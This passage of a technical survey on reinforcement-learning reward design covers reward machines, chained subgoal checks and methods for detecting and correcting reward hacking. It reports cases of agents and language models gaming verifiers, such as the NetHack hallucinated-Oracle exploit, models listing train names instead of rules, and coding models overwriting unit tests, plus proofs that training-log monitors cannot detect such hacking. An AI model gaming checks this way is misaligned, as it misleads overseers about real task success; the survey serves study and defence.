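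The search for α took up 72% of ROSKA's training, but ROSKA still used 11% less training in total than Eureka. On FrankaCabinet, ROSKA scored 0.85, compared with 0.31 for Eureka and 0.10 for a human-written reward. However, a later search by Chang and colleagues found a single reward that reached 1.00 on what appears to be the same task. Changing the reward may therefore be useful mainly when no available candidate works throughout training.

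ROSKA replaces its best reward and policy whenever a new pair scores higher, so a lucky score can displace a better pair. *InterEvolve* (2026) describes a more careful rule for humanoid robots. The system evaluates the strongest new reward program and the current best three times each, and replaces the current best only if the improvement exceeds the variation between runs.

The reward can also adapt continuously. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) alternated between training real robots and updating a learned reward on the robots' latest attempts. Performance improved over successive rounds, and a comparison with a fixed reward, using the same amount of data and training, suggested that the reward updates caused the improvement. *EvoRS* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, because a reward that was reliable for the initial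 model may fail once training has taught the model to exploit it.

### An error in the measure that chooses

Like the searches for a single dense reward, RHYVE, ORSO and ROSKA all need a trusted measure of the task, and any error in that measure affects the choice of reward. Zhang and colleagues call this a key limitation of their method.

Suppose a designer uses the faulty DoorKey check with the two-cell tolerance. One candidate reward gives bonuses for picking up the key and opening the door, and the other gives them for getting closer to the goal. If the layout allows the shortcut, a copy of the agent trained on the second reward may soon pass the check in every episode while the other copy is still learning to open the door. The second reward then wins every repeat by a wide margin, so RHYVE would class the comparison as reliable.

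ORSO would give the winning reward more training time. ROSKA could do more lasting harm because it also passes on the policy. Even if the next reward gave no bonus for getting close to the goal, the new agent could start out taking the shortcut, and the faulty check would still favour it.

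## Long-horizon tasks: what happens when the checks and rewards are chained

To mine a diamond in a Minecraft-like game, an agent first has to gather wood, then stone, then iron. A designer can write a check for each of these subgoals and reward the agent for passing it. In a long chain, errors in the checks add up, but a cheating agent also has to get past more checks.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, that tracks how far the agent has got. It has five parts:

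- a finite set of states, including an initial state and one or more final states
- a set of events, such as "the agent holds the key"
- a labelling function, which reads the environment's state and the agent's action and reports which event has occurred
- a transition function, which gives the next state for each combination of current state and event
- a reward function, which sets the payment for each transition.

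In practice, the labelling function is a set of small verifiers, one for each event. The machine's current state determines which of them matter.

Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, had GPT-4o write this machine for DoorKey:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent holds the key | Has key | +0.2 |
| Has key | The door is open | Door open | +0.3 |
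| Has key | The agent no longer holds the key | Start | −0.2 |
| Door open | The agent is on the goal | Finished | +1.0 |

An agent gets no reward for staying in a state, so it cannot collect rewards by idling with the key. Picking up and dropping the key repeatedly doesn't help either, because the discounted rewards never add up to more than the first 0.2.

The fixed order also protects the final reward. Suppose the goal test had the same two-cell tolerance as the faulty DoorKey check. If an agent took the six-step shortcut straight to the spot opposite the goal, the machine would still be in its start state, where it does not run the goal test, so it would give no reward. The agent could still exploit the tolerance after opening the door, but by then it would have done most of the task.

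### How a language model writes the machine

ARM-FM uses two copies of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. One copy, the generator, drafts the states, transitions and rewards from a description of the environment and the task. The other, the critic, checks the draft for missing events, unreachable states, unintended loops and reward sizes that would allow reward hacking. The generator then revises the draft. This process took three rounds for DoorKey.

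The generator also writes a Python function for each event, using a list of the environment's attributes, and a critic reviews the code. For example, the function for reaching the goal checks whether the object in the agent's cell has the type "goal".

Finally, each state gets an instruction in ordinary language, such as "pick up a blue key". A language model converts the instruction into a vector, which the agent receives along with its observation. Instructions with similar meanings have similar vectors, so the agent can apply what it learned from one subgoal to similar ones. In one demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third, made up of familiar subgoals, without further training. A single agent learning ten tasks at once did well only if it received both the machine's rewards and the vectors.

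In the MiniGrid experiments, Castanver and colleagues trained agents with a deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that learns the long-run value of each action. With the machine's rewards, the agents outperformed all the alternatives on every size of DoorKey. They also came close to the maximum reward on three harder tasks: UnlockToUnlock, BlockedUnlockPickup and KeyCorridor. A plain DQN agent, a DQN agent with a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose actions directly all made no progress on these three tasks.

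On BlockedUnlockPickup, as on some other tasks, none of Wang and colleagues' reward functions raised the success rate above 1%. This result is only loosely comparable with ARM-FM's, because ARM-FM's agents used a different algorithm and trained for ten million steps.

In Craftium, a three-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, a PPO agent with a generated machine learned the whole sequence from wood to diamond, while PPO alone made almost no progress. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the machine raised success rates on most of the tasks tested. All these results are averages over three seeds.

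The experiments show that intermediate rewards help, but not that a reward machine is the best way to supply them, because they did not compare it with a single dense reward function written by the same model. The agents also received the environment's own reward throughout, so they had a final check that the language model had not written.

The machine for UnlockToUnlock probably depended on this. When the agent enters the goal room, the machine gives a reward of 0.3 and moves to its final state, after which it gives no further reward. The agent would normally enter the room before picking up the ball inside it, so it would never receive the machine's reward of 1 for the ball.

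### What people had to correct

The machines for DoorKey, BlockedUnlockPickup and Craftium needed no human correction. A person stepped in for three other cases:

- UnlockPickup: the first machine did not allow for the agent dropping the key after picking it up.
- KeyCorridor: the first machine had too few intermediate rewards. A person suggested rewarding progress through doors and into new rooms.
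- Meta-World: the reward sizes led the robot to behaviour such as grasping the object without moving it to the target. A person rescaled the rewards and left the events unchanged.

In the Meta-World case, the person judged the events appropriate, so the fault was in the size of the reward for each one, which can give an agent bad incentives even when every check in the chain is correct.

Castanver and colleagues state two conditions under which the machine's rewards leave the best policy unchanged. No loop through the machine may have a positive total reward, and the final reward must be larger than anything the agent can collect without finishing. They say none of their machines has a positive loop, but the Meta-World machine printed in the paper does. The robot receives 0.2 for approaching the object and 0.4 for grasping it. Dropping the object subtracts 0.4 and returns the machine to its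 start state, so each loop of approaching, grasping and dropping has a total reward of 0.2.

Completing the task earns 2.9 from the machine before discounting, so 15 loops would earn more. The environment's own reward for success raises the number of loops needed somewhat. Nothing in the reported results suggests that the robots learned the loop, but a short program that adds up the rewards around every loop would have found it before training. Raising the penalty for dropping the object to 0.6 would remove the incentive to loop.

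The printed Craftium machine also contains an error. It attaches the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to nonexistent transitions out of the start state, so a program that followed it literally would reward only wood. The agents learned the whole sequence, so the code used in training was presumably different.

Mistakes like these could be common in machines that nobody inspects. When Castanver and colleagues had open models write machines for 1,000 tasks, larger models produced correct ones more often. But another language model judged whether the machines were correct, and it may have missed some errors.

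### How errors add up along a chain

Suppose a task has 20 subgoals. Each check misses 2% of real successes and accepts 2% of failures, and all errors are independent. A correct run passes every check with probability

0.98²⁰ = 67%.

If an agent completes none of the subgoals and all 20 checks test its run, the chance of at least one undeserved reward is 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%. The run counts as a complete success only if all 20 checks wrongly pass it, which has a probability of 0.02²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁴. A single final check with the same error rate would wrongly pass it 2% of the time.

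The result also depends on whether the subgoals have a fixed order. If they do, a check counts only after all the earlier ones have passed.

| | One final check | 20 checks, any order | 20 checks, fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct run passes everything | 98% | 67% | 67% |
| Average share of payments that a correct run earns | 98% | 98% | 81% |
| A run with no subgoal done earns something | 2% | 33% | 2% |
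| A run with no subgoal done passes everything | 2% | about 10⁻³⁴ | about 10⁻³⁴ |

Requiring the checks to pass in a fixed order makes undeserved rewards much rarer for an agent that does nothing, but if one check misses a real success, the agent can't earn any later reward. For 95% of correct runs to pass all 20 checks, each check could miss only about 0.26% of successes.

These error rates are for whole episodes, but a check normally runs at every step. For one check to have only a 2% chance of giving a false reward during a 640-step episode, its error rate per step can be no more than about 0.003%, if the errors at different steps are also independent.

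The figure of 10⁻³⁴ greatly overstates the protection. An agent that has actually completed 19 of the 20 subgoals needs to fool only one check to skip the last. The checks may also share a fault, for example if they all use the same function to find objects. If 1% of failed runs trigger a fault that makes all 20 checks pass, the full chain accepts at least 1% of failed runs. Exploits, unlike random errors, also become more common during training.

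Even so, a chain usually protects the final reward better than the intermediate ones, because an agent needs to exploit only one check to earn an undeserved intermediate reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, includes a Minecraft example of how this can happen. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent that had first learned from videos of human players, and rewarded it for obtaining a series of items. The agent found that if it clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment, the item appeared in the inventory without being crafted. The reward function counted the item as obtained, but the agent couldn't use it.

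The agent could therefore earn the reward for a crafting table without having the real table it needed to make a wooden pickaxe. The researchers believed this was the main reason it never learned to make the pickaxe. An agent pretrained only on the first few minutes of human games avoided this problem, probably because it already knew how to craft the basic items. Once an agent can reach the later rewards, faking an early item loses it more reward than it gains. The later checks can correct an early exploit in this way only if the agent sometimes reaches them without cheating.

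### NetHack: an agent that hallucinated its goal

NetHack is a text-based computer game from 1987 in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters and traps. Winning is so rare that researchers usually train agents on the game score instead. In a 2021 competition that Dharna and colleagues describe, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters rather than progressing through the dungeon.

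The NetHack Learning Environment, a version of the game for training agents, also has tasks with specific goals. In the Oracle task, the agent has to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching her and nothing before that.

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, added a dense reward learned from a language model's preferences. NetHack displays short messages such as "The door opens." Llama 2, a language model from Meta, compared pairs of these messages and chose the one that suggested better play. The researchers then trained a small network r to predict these choices, using

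P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

During training, the agent received a reward for each message with a high enough score. This reward shrank each time the same message appeared again in an episode, so the agent gained less from repeating one event. The agent's total reward was a weighted sum of this dense reward and the environment's own reward.

The dense reward worked well on other tasks. An agent trained on it alone reached a higher game score than one trained directly on the score. On the Oracle task, agents that combined the two rewards succeeded about 30% of the time according to Klissarov and colleagues, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations.

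But the researchers watched the agent play and saw that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, a monster that causes hallucinations when eaten, and then killed and ate it. While the agent's character hallucinated, the game displayed monsters as other, randomly chosen characters. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking it. If it survived long enough, the game displayed the monster as the Oracle, and the environment recorded a success.

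The environment's success check tested whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle, when it should have tested the character's real identity or at least rejected successes during hallucination. Researchers had written this check for a public benchmark, and earlier agents had never exposed the problem. A verifier can therefore seem reliable for years because no agent has been capable enough to exploit it.

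Agents trained on the environment's reward alone did not find the exploit. The dense reward helped the agent learn to survive and fight, and the agent then used these skills to satisfy the faulty check. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, where two rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately produce unwanted behaviour together. Testing a verifier and a dense reward separately may therefore miss an exploit that appears only when an agent trains on both.

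Rewording Llama 2's prompt while keeping almost the same meaning changed the dense reward only slightly, but the agent then learned to go down into the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. An ensemble of dense rewards from different prompts might not have solved the problem, because the faulty check would still have given a reward of 50 for a hallucination.

Correcting the check is more reliable. When the task counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating, Motif still performed well, though with a lower success rate. A chain of checks would also have blocked this particular exploit. If the agent had first needed to reach the fifth level, it would have earned nothing by staying on the first. It could still have looked for a hallucinogen after reaching the fifth level, but it would have made most of the journey as intended.

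*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) later removed one of Motif's practical limitations, the need for a set of recorded games before training. Motif's recordings came from agents trained on the game score. The new system, ONI, sends messages from the agent's own games to a language model while the agent trains. In its most successful version, the language model labels messages as helpful or unhelpful, and a classifier is trained on those labels. The language model labels only about 0.04% of the observations, and the classifier covers the rest.

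This version matched Motif on every task except the Oracle task, where it did worse than Motif but far better than an agent without a dense reward. Zheng and colleagues knew of the exploit but kept the Oracle task because it is still a hard sparse-reward problem. But unless the check excludes hallucinations, the success rate does not show how often an agent found the real Oracle, and a lower rate than Motif's could mean either weaker play or fewer hallucinations.

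### Checkpoints recorded during play

A designer can record what the environment looks like when each subgoal is complete, instead of writing a program for it. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train language model agents on household tasks, simulated science experiments and everyday apps.

One language model, the proposer, explores the environment, announces a task and carries it out. Each time the proposer completes a subtask, the system saves the change from the starting state as a checkpoint. A second model, the solver, then starts from the same state and tries the task without seeing the checkpoints. The solver receives a reward of 1 if its final state matches the proposer's. Otherwise, its reward is the fraction of checkpoints it matched at any point.

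Because the proposer reached every checkpoint itself, each subtask is known to be possible. Comparing states also requires no judge or generated code. The system can still check the wrong thing if the proposer's description doesn't match what it did.

The checkpoints address a problem with GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. If the solver succeeds with probability p and the group has G attempts, a reward of 0 or 1 gives no signal with probability

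pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

With p = 1% and G = 8, this is 92%. If a failed attempt completes no subtask half the time, one subtask 30% of the time and two subtasks 20% of the time, the probability that eight failed attempts all receive the same partial reward is 0.5⁸ + 0.3⁸ + 0.2⁸, or about 0.4%. If the solver used larger groups instead, with a reward of 0 or 1, it would need 69 attempts per group at p = 1% and about 690 at p = 0.1% to get a signal from at least half the groups.

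On AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with Explorer-Zero reached a success rate of 59.7% without human-written training tasks. Training on human-written tasks gave 62.7%, and the best competing method that didn't use them gave 51.9%. With 4-billion-parameter models, Explorer-Zero beat the same competitor by 18.7 percentage points on the household tasks and by 7.2 points on the science experiments.

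The reward formula, however, counts a checkpoint even if the solver later undoes it, so a failed attempt that matches every checkpoint at some point earns 1, the same as a success. For example, an agent that has to heat a mug and put it on a shelf could do both and then take the mug off the shelf. Capping the reward for failed attempts at 0.9 would ensure that a success earns more.

The proposer earns a bonus for each checkpoint, so it has an incentive to add more. A filter rejects duplicates, but only if two checkpoints record the same change and have similar descriptions. The proposer could record one change twice in different words and receive two bonuses. The solver would also receive two shares of the partial reward for the same work.

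### Dense rewards for long robot tasks

Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, compared several rewards for a simulated household robot that already had some skill from imitating demonstrations. Its tasks include finding an object in a large house, fetching it and visiting every room. The researchers combined three rewards:

- Progress: Claude 3.7 Sonnet divides the task into subgoals using a map of the rooms and objects, and Amazon's vision-language model Nova Pro estimates progress from the robot's camera images.
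- Certainty: the robot earns more when its policy concentrates on a few actions instead of spreading its probability evenly.
- Success: the benchmark's own check pays a reward for completing the task.

The robot receives a progress reward only when the estimate exceeds its previous maximum, so it can't be rewarded twice for the same progress by going back and forth. The total also can't exceed 1. But if the estimates are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, and the 0.9 is a mistake, the robot receives a large reward for it and then nothing until the estimate rises above 0.9. The system therefore discards any estimate that is far above the median of its neighbours. This removes isolated errors, but not those caused by misidentifying an object in many images in a row.

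The progress reward is used only in the first 200,000 steps, less than 0.5% of the longer training runs, to teach the critic which situations are promising. The robot then trains on the rewards for certainty and success, so it has little chance to exploit mistakes in the progress estimates.

The table shows the success rates with each part of the reward.

| Reward | Fetch an object | Find an object | Find an object from its use |
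|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 65.2% | 85.0% | 79.7% |
| Success and progress | 68.0% | 87.1% | 89.0% |
| Success and certainty | 69.2% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| All three | 70.7% | 87.6% | 90.1% |

The biggest improvements were on the last task, which was not part of the robot's original training. Adding either dense reward raised success on that task by 9 to 10 percentage points. Across the three tasks, using both rewards added only 0.4 to 1.5 points over the better one alone. The results include no measure of variation between runs.

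The paper's headline gain of up to 56 percentage points is measured from the robot's success rate before reinforcement learning. On the fetching task, the full method raised success from 14.0% to 70.7%, but training on the success check alone raised it to 65.2%. The dense rewards therefore account for only about a tenth of the gain. A sparse reward can work for a long task if the agent is skilled enough at the start.

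The certainty reward could also cause reward flooding. For a policy with n possible actions, where action i has probability πᵢ, it is

−(1/n) × Σ log(n × πᵢ).

The robot has 20 actions. If one has a probability of 0.81 and the others 0.01 each, the certainty reward is 1.39, or 0.139 per step after applying its weight of 0.1. If the robot stays this certain throughout a very long episode, these rewards add up to 13.9 with γ = 0.99. The weighted reward for success is only 10 if the benchmark's check returns 1, so the robot would get more reward by never finishing the task.

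The measured success rates show that this did not happen on a large scale. But Yong and colleagues report that increasing the weight on certainty made performance collapse, so the balance between the rewards matters.

None of these long-horizon studies compares a single proxy reward, a generated verifier, a reward ensemble and a verifier combined with an ensemble on the same task. The robot study comes closest because it tests the parts of its reward separately and together. But all four versions use the benchmark's own success check, so the study does not show how a generated verifier would perform. It does not test an ensemble either, because its two dense rewards measure different things at different stages of training, whereas ensemble members would score the same behaviour at the same time.

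## Detecting and correcting reward hacking during training

During training, the share of attempts a verifier accepts can keep rising while the agent completes the task less often. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens and what a designer needs to know to stop it. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains language models on automatic checks. The same reasoning applies to control if we replace responses with episodes and ignore discounting.

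### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Let p be the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, and let q, the hacked share, be the share of those accepted attempts that are really failures. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct attempt, so correct attempts make up p(1 − q) of the total. If ṗ and q̇ are the rates at which p and q change, the share of correct attempts changes at the rate

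(1 − q)ṗ − pq̇.

The first term is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more attempts. The second is the correctness lost because more of the accepted attempts are errors. Correctness therefore falls when

pq̇ > (1 − q)ṗ.

Suppose a DoorKey agent trains on the faulty check with the two-cell tolerance. The check accepts half of its episodes (p = 0.50), and 40% of those are shortcuts (q = 0.40), so 30% of all episodes are genuine solutions. After a little more training, p rises to 0.51 and q to 0.42. The rise in p adds 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006 to the share of genuine solutions, but the rise in q subtracts 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.010, so the share falls to 29.6% while the average reward goes up. If q had risen by only 0.012, the two effects would have cancelled out.

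Moya and colleagues analyse an idealised form of training in which every update follows the exact gradient, the direction that increases p fastest. p then never falls, so the reward curve doesn't show when correctness starts to drop.

### What makes the hacked share grow

Attempts fall into three groups: correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones. For each group, there is a direction in which changing the policy's parameters makes that group more likely. If we call these directions s_G, s_H and s_N, the hacked share grows when

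(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call the term containing q "hack bias". The reward reinforces every accepted attempt equally, so accepted errors account for more of the update as they become more common. Hack bias is never negative and increases with q, so hacking can reinforce itself.

The other term, leakage, is positive if the changes that favour correct attempts over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct attempts. In DoorKey, learning to walk straight towards the goal could make leakage positive, because it leads the agent to the spot on the wrong side of the wall. Learning to pick up the key and open the door would make it negative, and negative leakage can outweigh hack bias.

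The researchers tested this in a contextual bandit, a task in which each attempt is a single choice. Each of the eight prompts had 16 correct answers, 16 accepted errors and 16 rejected answers, and p started at two thirds. In the main set-up, leakage was −1 and hack bias was 4q at the start, so the formula predicts initial growth in the hacked share if q starts above 0.25. When q started at 0.1, reward and correctness rose together. At 0.3, correctness rose at first and then fell, and at 0.5 it fell throughout.

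With q starting at 0.3, changing only the features of the rejected answers could make correctness fall early, fall late or not fall at all. The harm from a verifier's flaw can therefore depend on how the agent fails as well as on the flaw itself.

Sparse-reward tasks are especially vulnerable to reward hacking. In the simplest case, with one possible attempt of each kind and a separate parameter for each, hacks make up a growing share of accepted attempts whenever incorrect attempts that the verifier accepts are more common than correct ones. An untrained agent that finds an exploit 100 times and the real solution 10 times would start in this position.

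### What the training record cannot reveal

A designer might hope to spot hacking in the training logs. Moya and colleagues prove three limits on this, even if the record contains every attempt, verdict, parameter and gradient:

- Detection: no monitor that uses only this record can reliably tell whether there are any accepted errors.
- Identification: even if the designer knows that some exist, no monitor can guarantee to find out which accepted attempts are wrong.
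- Control: no correction based only on this record can guarantee to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct attempts.

Suppose that in one world every attempt the verifier accepts is correct, and in another some are wrong. If the verifier accepts the same attempts in both worlds, the agent receives the same rewards, makes the same updates and produces the same record. A monitor that relies on this record must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

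The other two limits can be seen by comparing two worlds in which the correct attempts and the accepted errors are swapped. Any guess about whether a particular attempt is correct will be right in one world and wrong in the other. Likewise, an update that removes errors in one world removes correct attempts in the other.

Common safeguards have the same limit. A penalty for moving away from the original policy restricts how much behaviour changes, but doesn't ensure that it improves. In the bandit, Moya and colleagues also tried penalising the size of the reward gradient. At its strongest setting, this penalty succeeded less than a quarter of the time in reducing errors without also reducing correct answers. It never succeeded when the labels were swapped.

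These are limits on guarantees, so a monitor can still work on a particular task if it uses knowledge about that task. For example, a person who watches a DoorKey agent stop in the first room can tell that it has failed because they know, independently of the verifier, what the task is.

### Correcting the policy with audits

An audit supplies this outside knowledge by revealing whether an accepted attempt is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits in a method called projected audit correction:

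1. Use the audited errors to estimate the direction in which accepted errors become more likely.
2. Remove any part of this direction that would change the overall acceptance rate.
3. Add a step in the opposite direction to the normal training update.

The second step is needed because correct attempts and errors depend on the same parameters, so suppressing errors can also suppress correct attempts. Every accepted attempt is either correct or wrong, so if the correction lowers accepted errors by 2 percentage points without changing the total acceptance rate, it must raise accepted correct attempts by 2 points.

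The correction still has to outweigh the reward's push towards errors. Let λ be its strength, κ a measure of how effectively it acts on the hacked share, and D an upper limit on the reward's push. If the audits cover every accepted error that the agent produces and the correction stays effective, then

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + [D/(4λκ)](1 − e^(−λκt)).

With D = 0.4 and λκ = 1, the upper limit on the hacked share approaches 10%. Doubling λ lowers this limit to 5% if D and κ stay the same.

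The designer can audit a random sample of accepted attempts. If each attempt has a 25% chance of an audit, counting each audited error four times gives the right update direction on average, though individual estimates are noisier. This doesn't correct for errors in attempts that have no chance of an audit.

In the bandit with a neural network policy, projected correction reduced errors and increased correct answers. Without the projection, the correction at first reduced both errors and correct answers. Ordinary training increased errors.

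The researchers then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace six digits with twelve others according to a table of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also included a hint with the right last two digits but a mistake earlier on, so the model could easily exploit the verifier by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned from a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. The table shows test results after 20 rounds of training, averaged over five seeds.

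| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, 25% audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without projection, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without projection, 25% audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

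Ordinary training almost eliminated correct answers while the acceptance rate approached 100%. Auditing reversed this, and at the 25% audit rate the projected correction needed an average of only 72 audits per run. The projection did not improve the final result, but the model learned faster with it. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

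In the idealised analysis, if the audits find every accepted error, the correction without projection at λ = 1 is the same as giving those errors no reward. A designer who can audit every accepted attempt could therefore just withhold the reward from the failures, and this simpler method may be good enough.

The experiment was also easier than sparse control because the model already answered correctly 30.5% of the time, so there was plenty of correct behaviour to reinforce. If an agent has found only the shortcut, audits can discourage it but cannot show the agent how to solve the task.

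### When a second evaluator helps

The argument about identical records also applies to ensembles. Several verifiers are equivalent to one verifier that returns several verdicts, and any two possible truths that fit all the verdicts produce the same record. A second verifier therefore helps only if it provides information about correctness that the first does not.

Suppose the faulty DoorKey check accepts 100 episodes, 40 of which are shortcuts. A second check with the same tolerance also accepts all 100, so the designer learns nothing from it, or from ten more copies. This is the extreme case of the correlated errors that limit reward ensembles. A check for whether the agent has opened the door rejects all 40 shortcuts.

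If neither verifier ever rejects a correct attempt, any attempt on which they disagree must be wrong, and the designer can safely require both to accept. In practice, the second verifier may reject some correct attempts. A disagreement then shows only that one of the two is mistaken, and an audit has to determine which. Auditing disagreements is a good way to find errors, but the designer should also audit a random sample of attempts that every evaluator accepts, to catch errors they all share.

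### Correcting for random errors

If a verifier's mistakes are random and their rates are known, a simple formula removes their effect on the average reward. Let ρ₀ be the probability that the verifier accepts a failure and ρ₁ the probability that it rejects a success, so that Youden's J is 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. To turn the average rewards for failure and success, ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₁, into 0 and 1, subtract ρ₀ from the verdict R and divide by J:

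corrected reward = (R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

For example, if the verifier accepts 1% of failures and rejects 20% of successes, an accepted attempt gets a reward of 0.99/0.79 = 1.253 and a rejected one gets −0.01/0.79 = −0.013. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.253 − 0.2 × 0.013 = 1 for a success and 0.01 × 1.253 − 0.99 × 0.013 = 0 for a failure.

If the verifier's error rates are constant, the correction formula only shifts and rescales the reward, so a policy with a higher acceptance rate still gets a higher average score. Standard GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which cancels the correction. The correction is still useful if error rates differ between tasks, or if the designer wants to add the verdict to a dense reward on a known scale.

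The correction formula fails once the agent can seek out the verifier's errors, because it makes them no less attractive to exploit. The 1% false-positive rate is an average over all failures, but the faulty DoorKey check accepts the shortcut every time. The shortcut therefore earns 1.253 after correction, while genuine solutions average 1 because the verifier rejects a fifth of them.

Updating the rates during training can make matters worse. Suppose the shortcut becomes so common that the verifier accepts 90% of all failures. The denominator is then 1 − 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.1, so an accepted attempt earns −1 and a rejected one earns 9. Successes still earn 1 on average and failures 0, but the agent can earn the most by failing in a way the verifier always rejects.

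### Automatic detectors and their false alarms

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six detectors for control agents and tested them in games, simulated robots, grid worlds and three environments designed to provoke hacking. The detectors look for:

- an unusual ratio between the proxy reward and the true reward
- a fall in the correlation between the two
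- sequences of actions that a model of normal behaviour finds hard to predict
- scores far outside the usual range
- unusual statistical patterns in the reward signal, such as sudden jumps
- interference with the program that computes the reward.

Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes for comparison. The detectors found 81.7% of the hacked episodes, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

Two of the detectors use the true reward, which a designer often can't measure during training. In sparse tasks, an agent's first real success is also unusual, so the detectors for unusual actions and scores may flag the behaviour that training should reinforce.

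The proportion of correct alarms also depends on how common hacking is. If a fifth of the labelled episodes were hacked, the published figures imply that the detectors flagged about 5.6% of normal episodes. At that rate, in a run of 10,000 episodes with 100 hacked ones, they would catch about 82 hacked episodes and raise about 560 false alarms, so only 13% of the alarms would be correct. Such detectors are more useful for choosing which episodes to review than for changing the reward automatically.

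Shihab and colleagues counted each of the other 13,091 episodes in the study as hacked if at least three detectors agreed. They acknowledge that this is circular, so they calculated detection rates only on the labelled set. Their mitigation techniques reduced hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled tests, but also lowered performance by 9.1%. They warn that the trade-off is harder in practice, partly because agents can adapt to the detectors.

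### Changing the problem to expose a shortcut

A more targeted test changes details that should not matter and checks whether the solution still works. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains, some going east and some west, and the language model has to find a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The ordinary verifier checks only whether the answer gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle.

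A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name. To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car and checked the same answer again. A list of the old names then fails, while a real rule about colour still works. The test needs only the model's answer, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are hidden.

Across 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 took the shortcut 4 times and the much smaller GPT-5 nano 368 times. Some answers listed the trains openly, while others disguised the list as a rule by naming particular cars. The models that had not trained on verifiable rewards never took the shortcut. Two of the three OLMo-3 models, which had trained on such rewards, never took it either, so this kind of training does not always lead to shortcuts. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI had trained the GPT models.

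A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, one with the ordinary verifier and one with the verifier that renames the objects. With the ordinary verifier, the two scores stayed close together for about 250 steps, but after 500 steps the ordinary score was about 3.5 points higher (the maximum score is 10). With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment used only one run for each verifier, but the difference was large.

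A DoorKey designer could compare an agent's performance on layouts where the wall runs beside the goal with its performance on layouts with a free column between the wall and the goal. The two-cell shortcut is possible only in the first kind, so an agent that depends on it will do much worse in the second. Helff and colleagues rechecked a finished answer, but in control the agent has to act again in the altered test. Its performance could therefore also drop because it has not learned to handle the new layout, and the designer has to watch some episodes to tell which explanation is right.

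### Why a verifier can become outdated

A verifier that was safe for an early agent may be unsafe for a later one, because more training or computing time gives the agent more chances to find an exploit. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model took no shortcuts, but its successor OLMo-3.1, which was trained with reinforcement learning for longer, took 13. GPT-5 mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. Helff and colleagues also cite coding models that overwrote unit tests, deleted checks or stopped a program early to get a passing score.

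Similarly, the faulty success check in NetHack became a problem once an agent could survive long enough to hallucinate. In the OLMo-3 training run, a single test at step 200 would have found almost nothing wrong.

However, more capable models do not always exploit a verifier more. GPT-5 took far fewer shortcuts than GPT-5 nano and solved many more of the hardest puzzles. An agent has less reason to cheat if it can do the real task. The risk is probably greatest when the agent can find the exploit but not yet the solution, which could be the case for much of training on a sparse-reward task. Tests run before training therefore need to be repeated as the agent improves.

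### Repairing a reward with human preferences

If an audit reveals a flaw in a dense reward, the designer can rewrite the code or learn a correction. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original proxy reward and add a learned term g:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g.

Preference-Based Reward Repair trains an agent on the current reward and compares its attempts with those of a reference policy, such as an existing controller or an imitation of human behaviour. A person chooses the better attempt in each pair. A neural network then learns a correction, g, that makes the repaired reward agree with these choices, and the process repeats.

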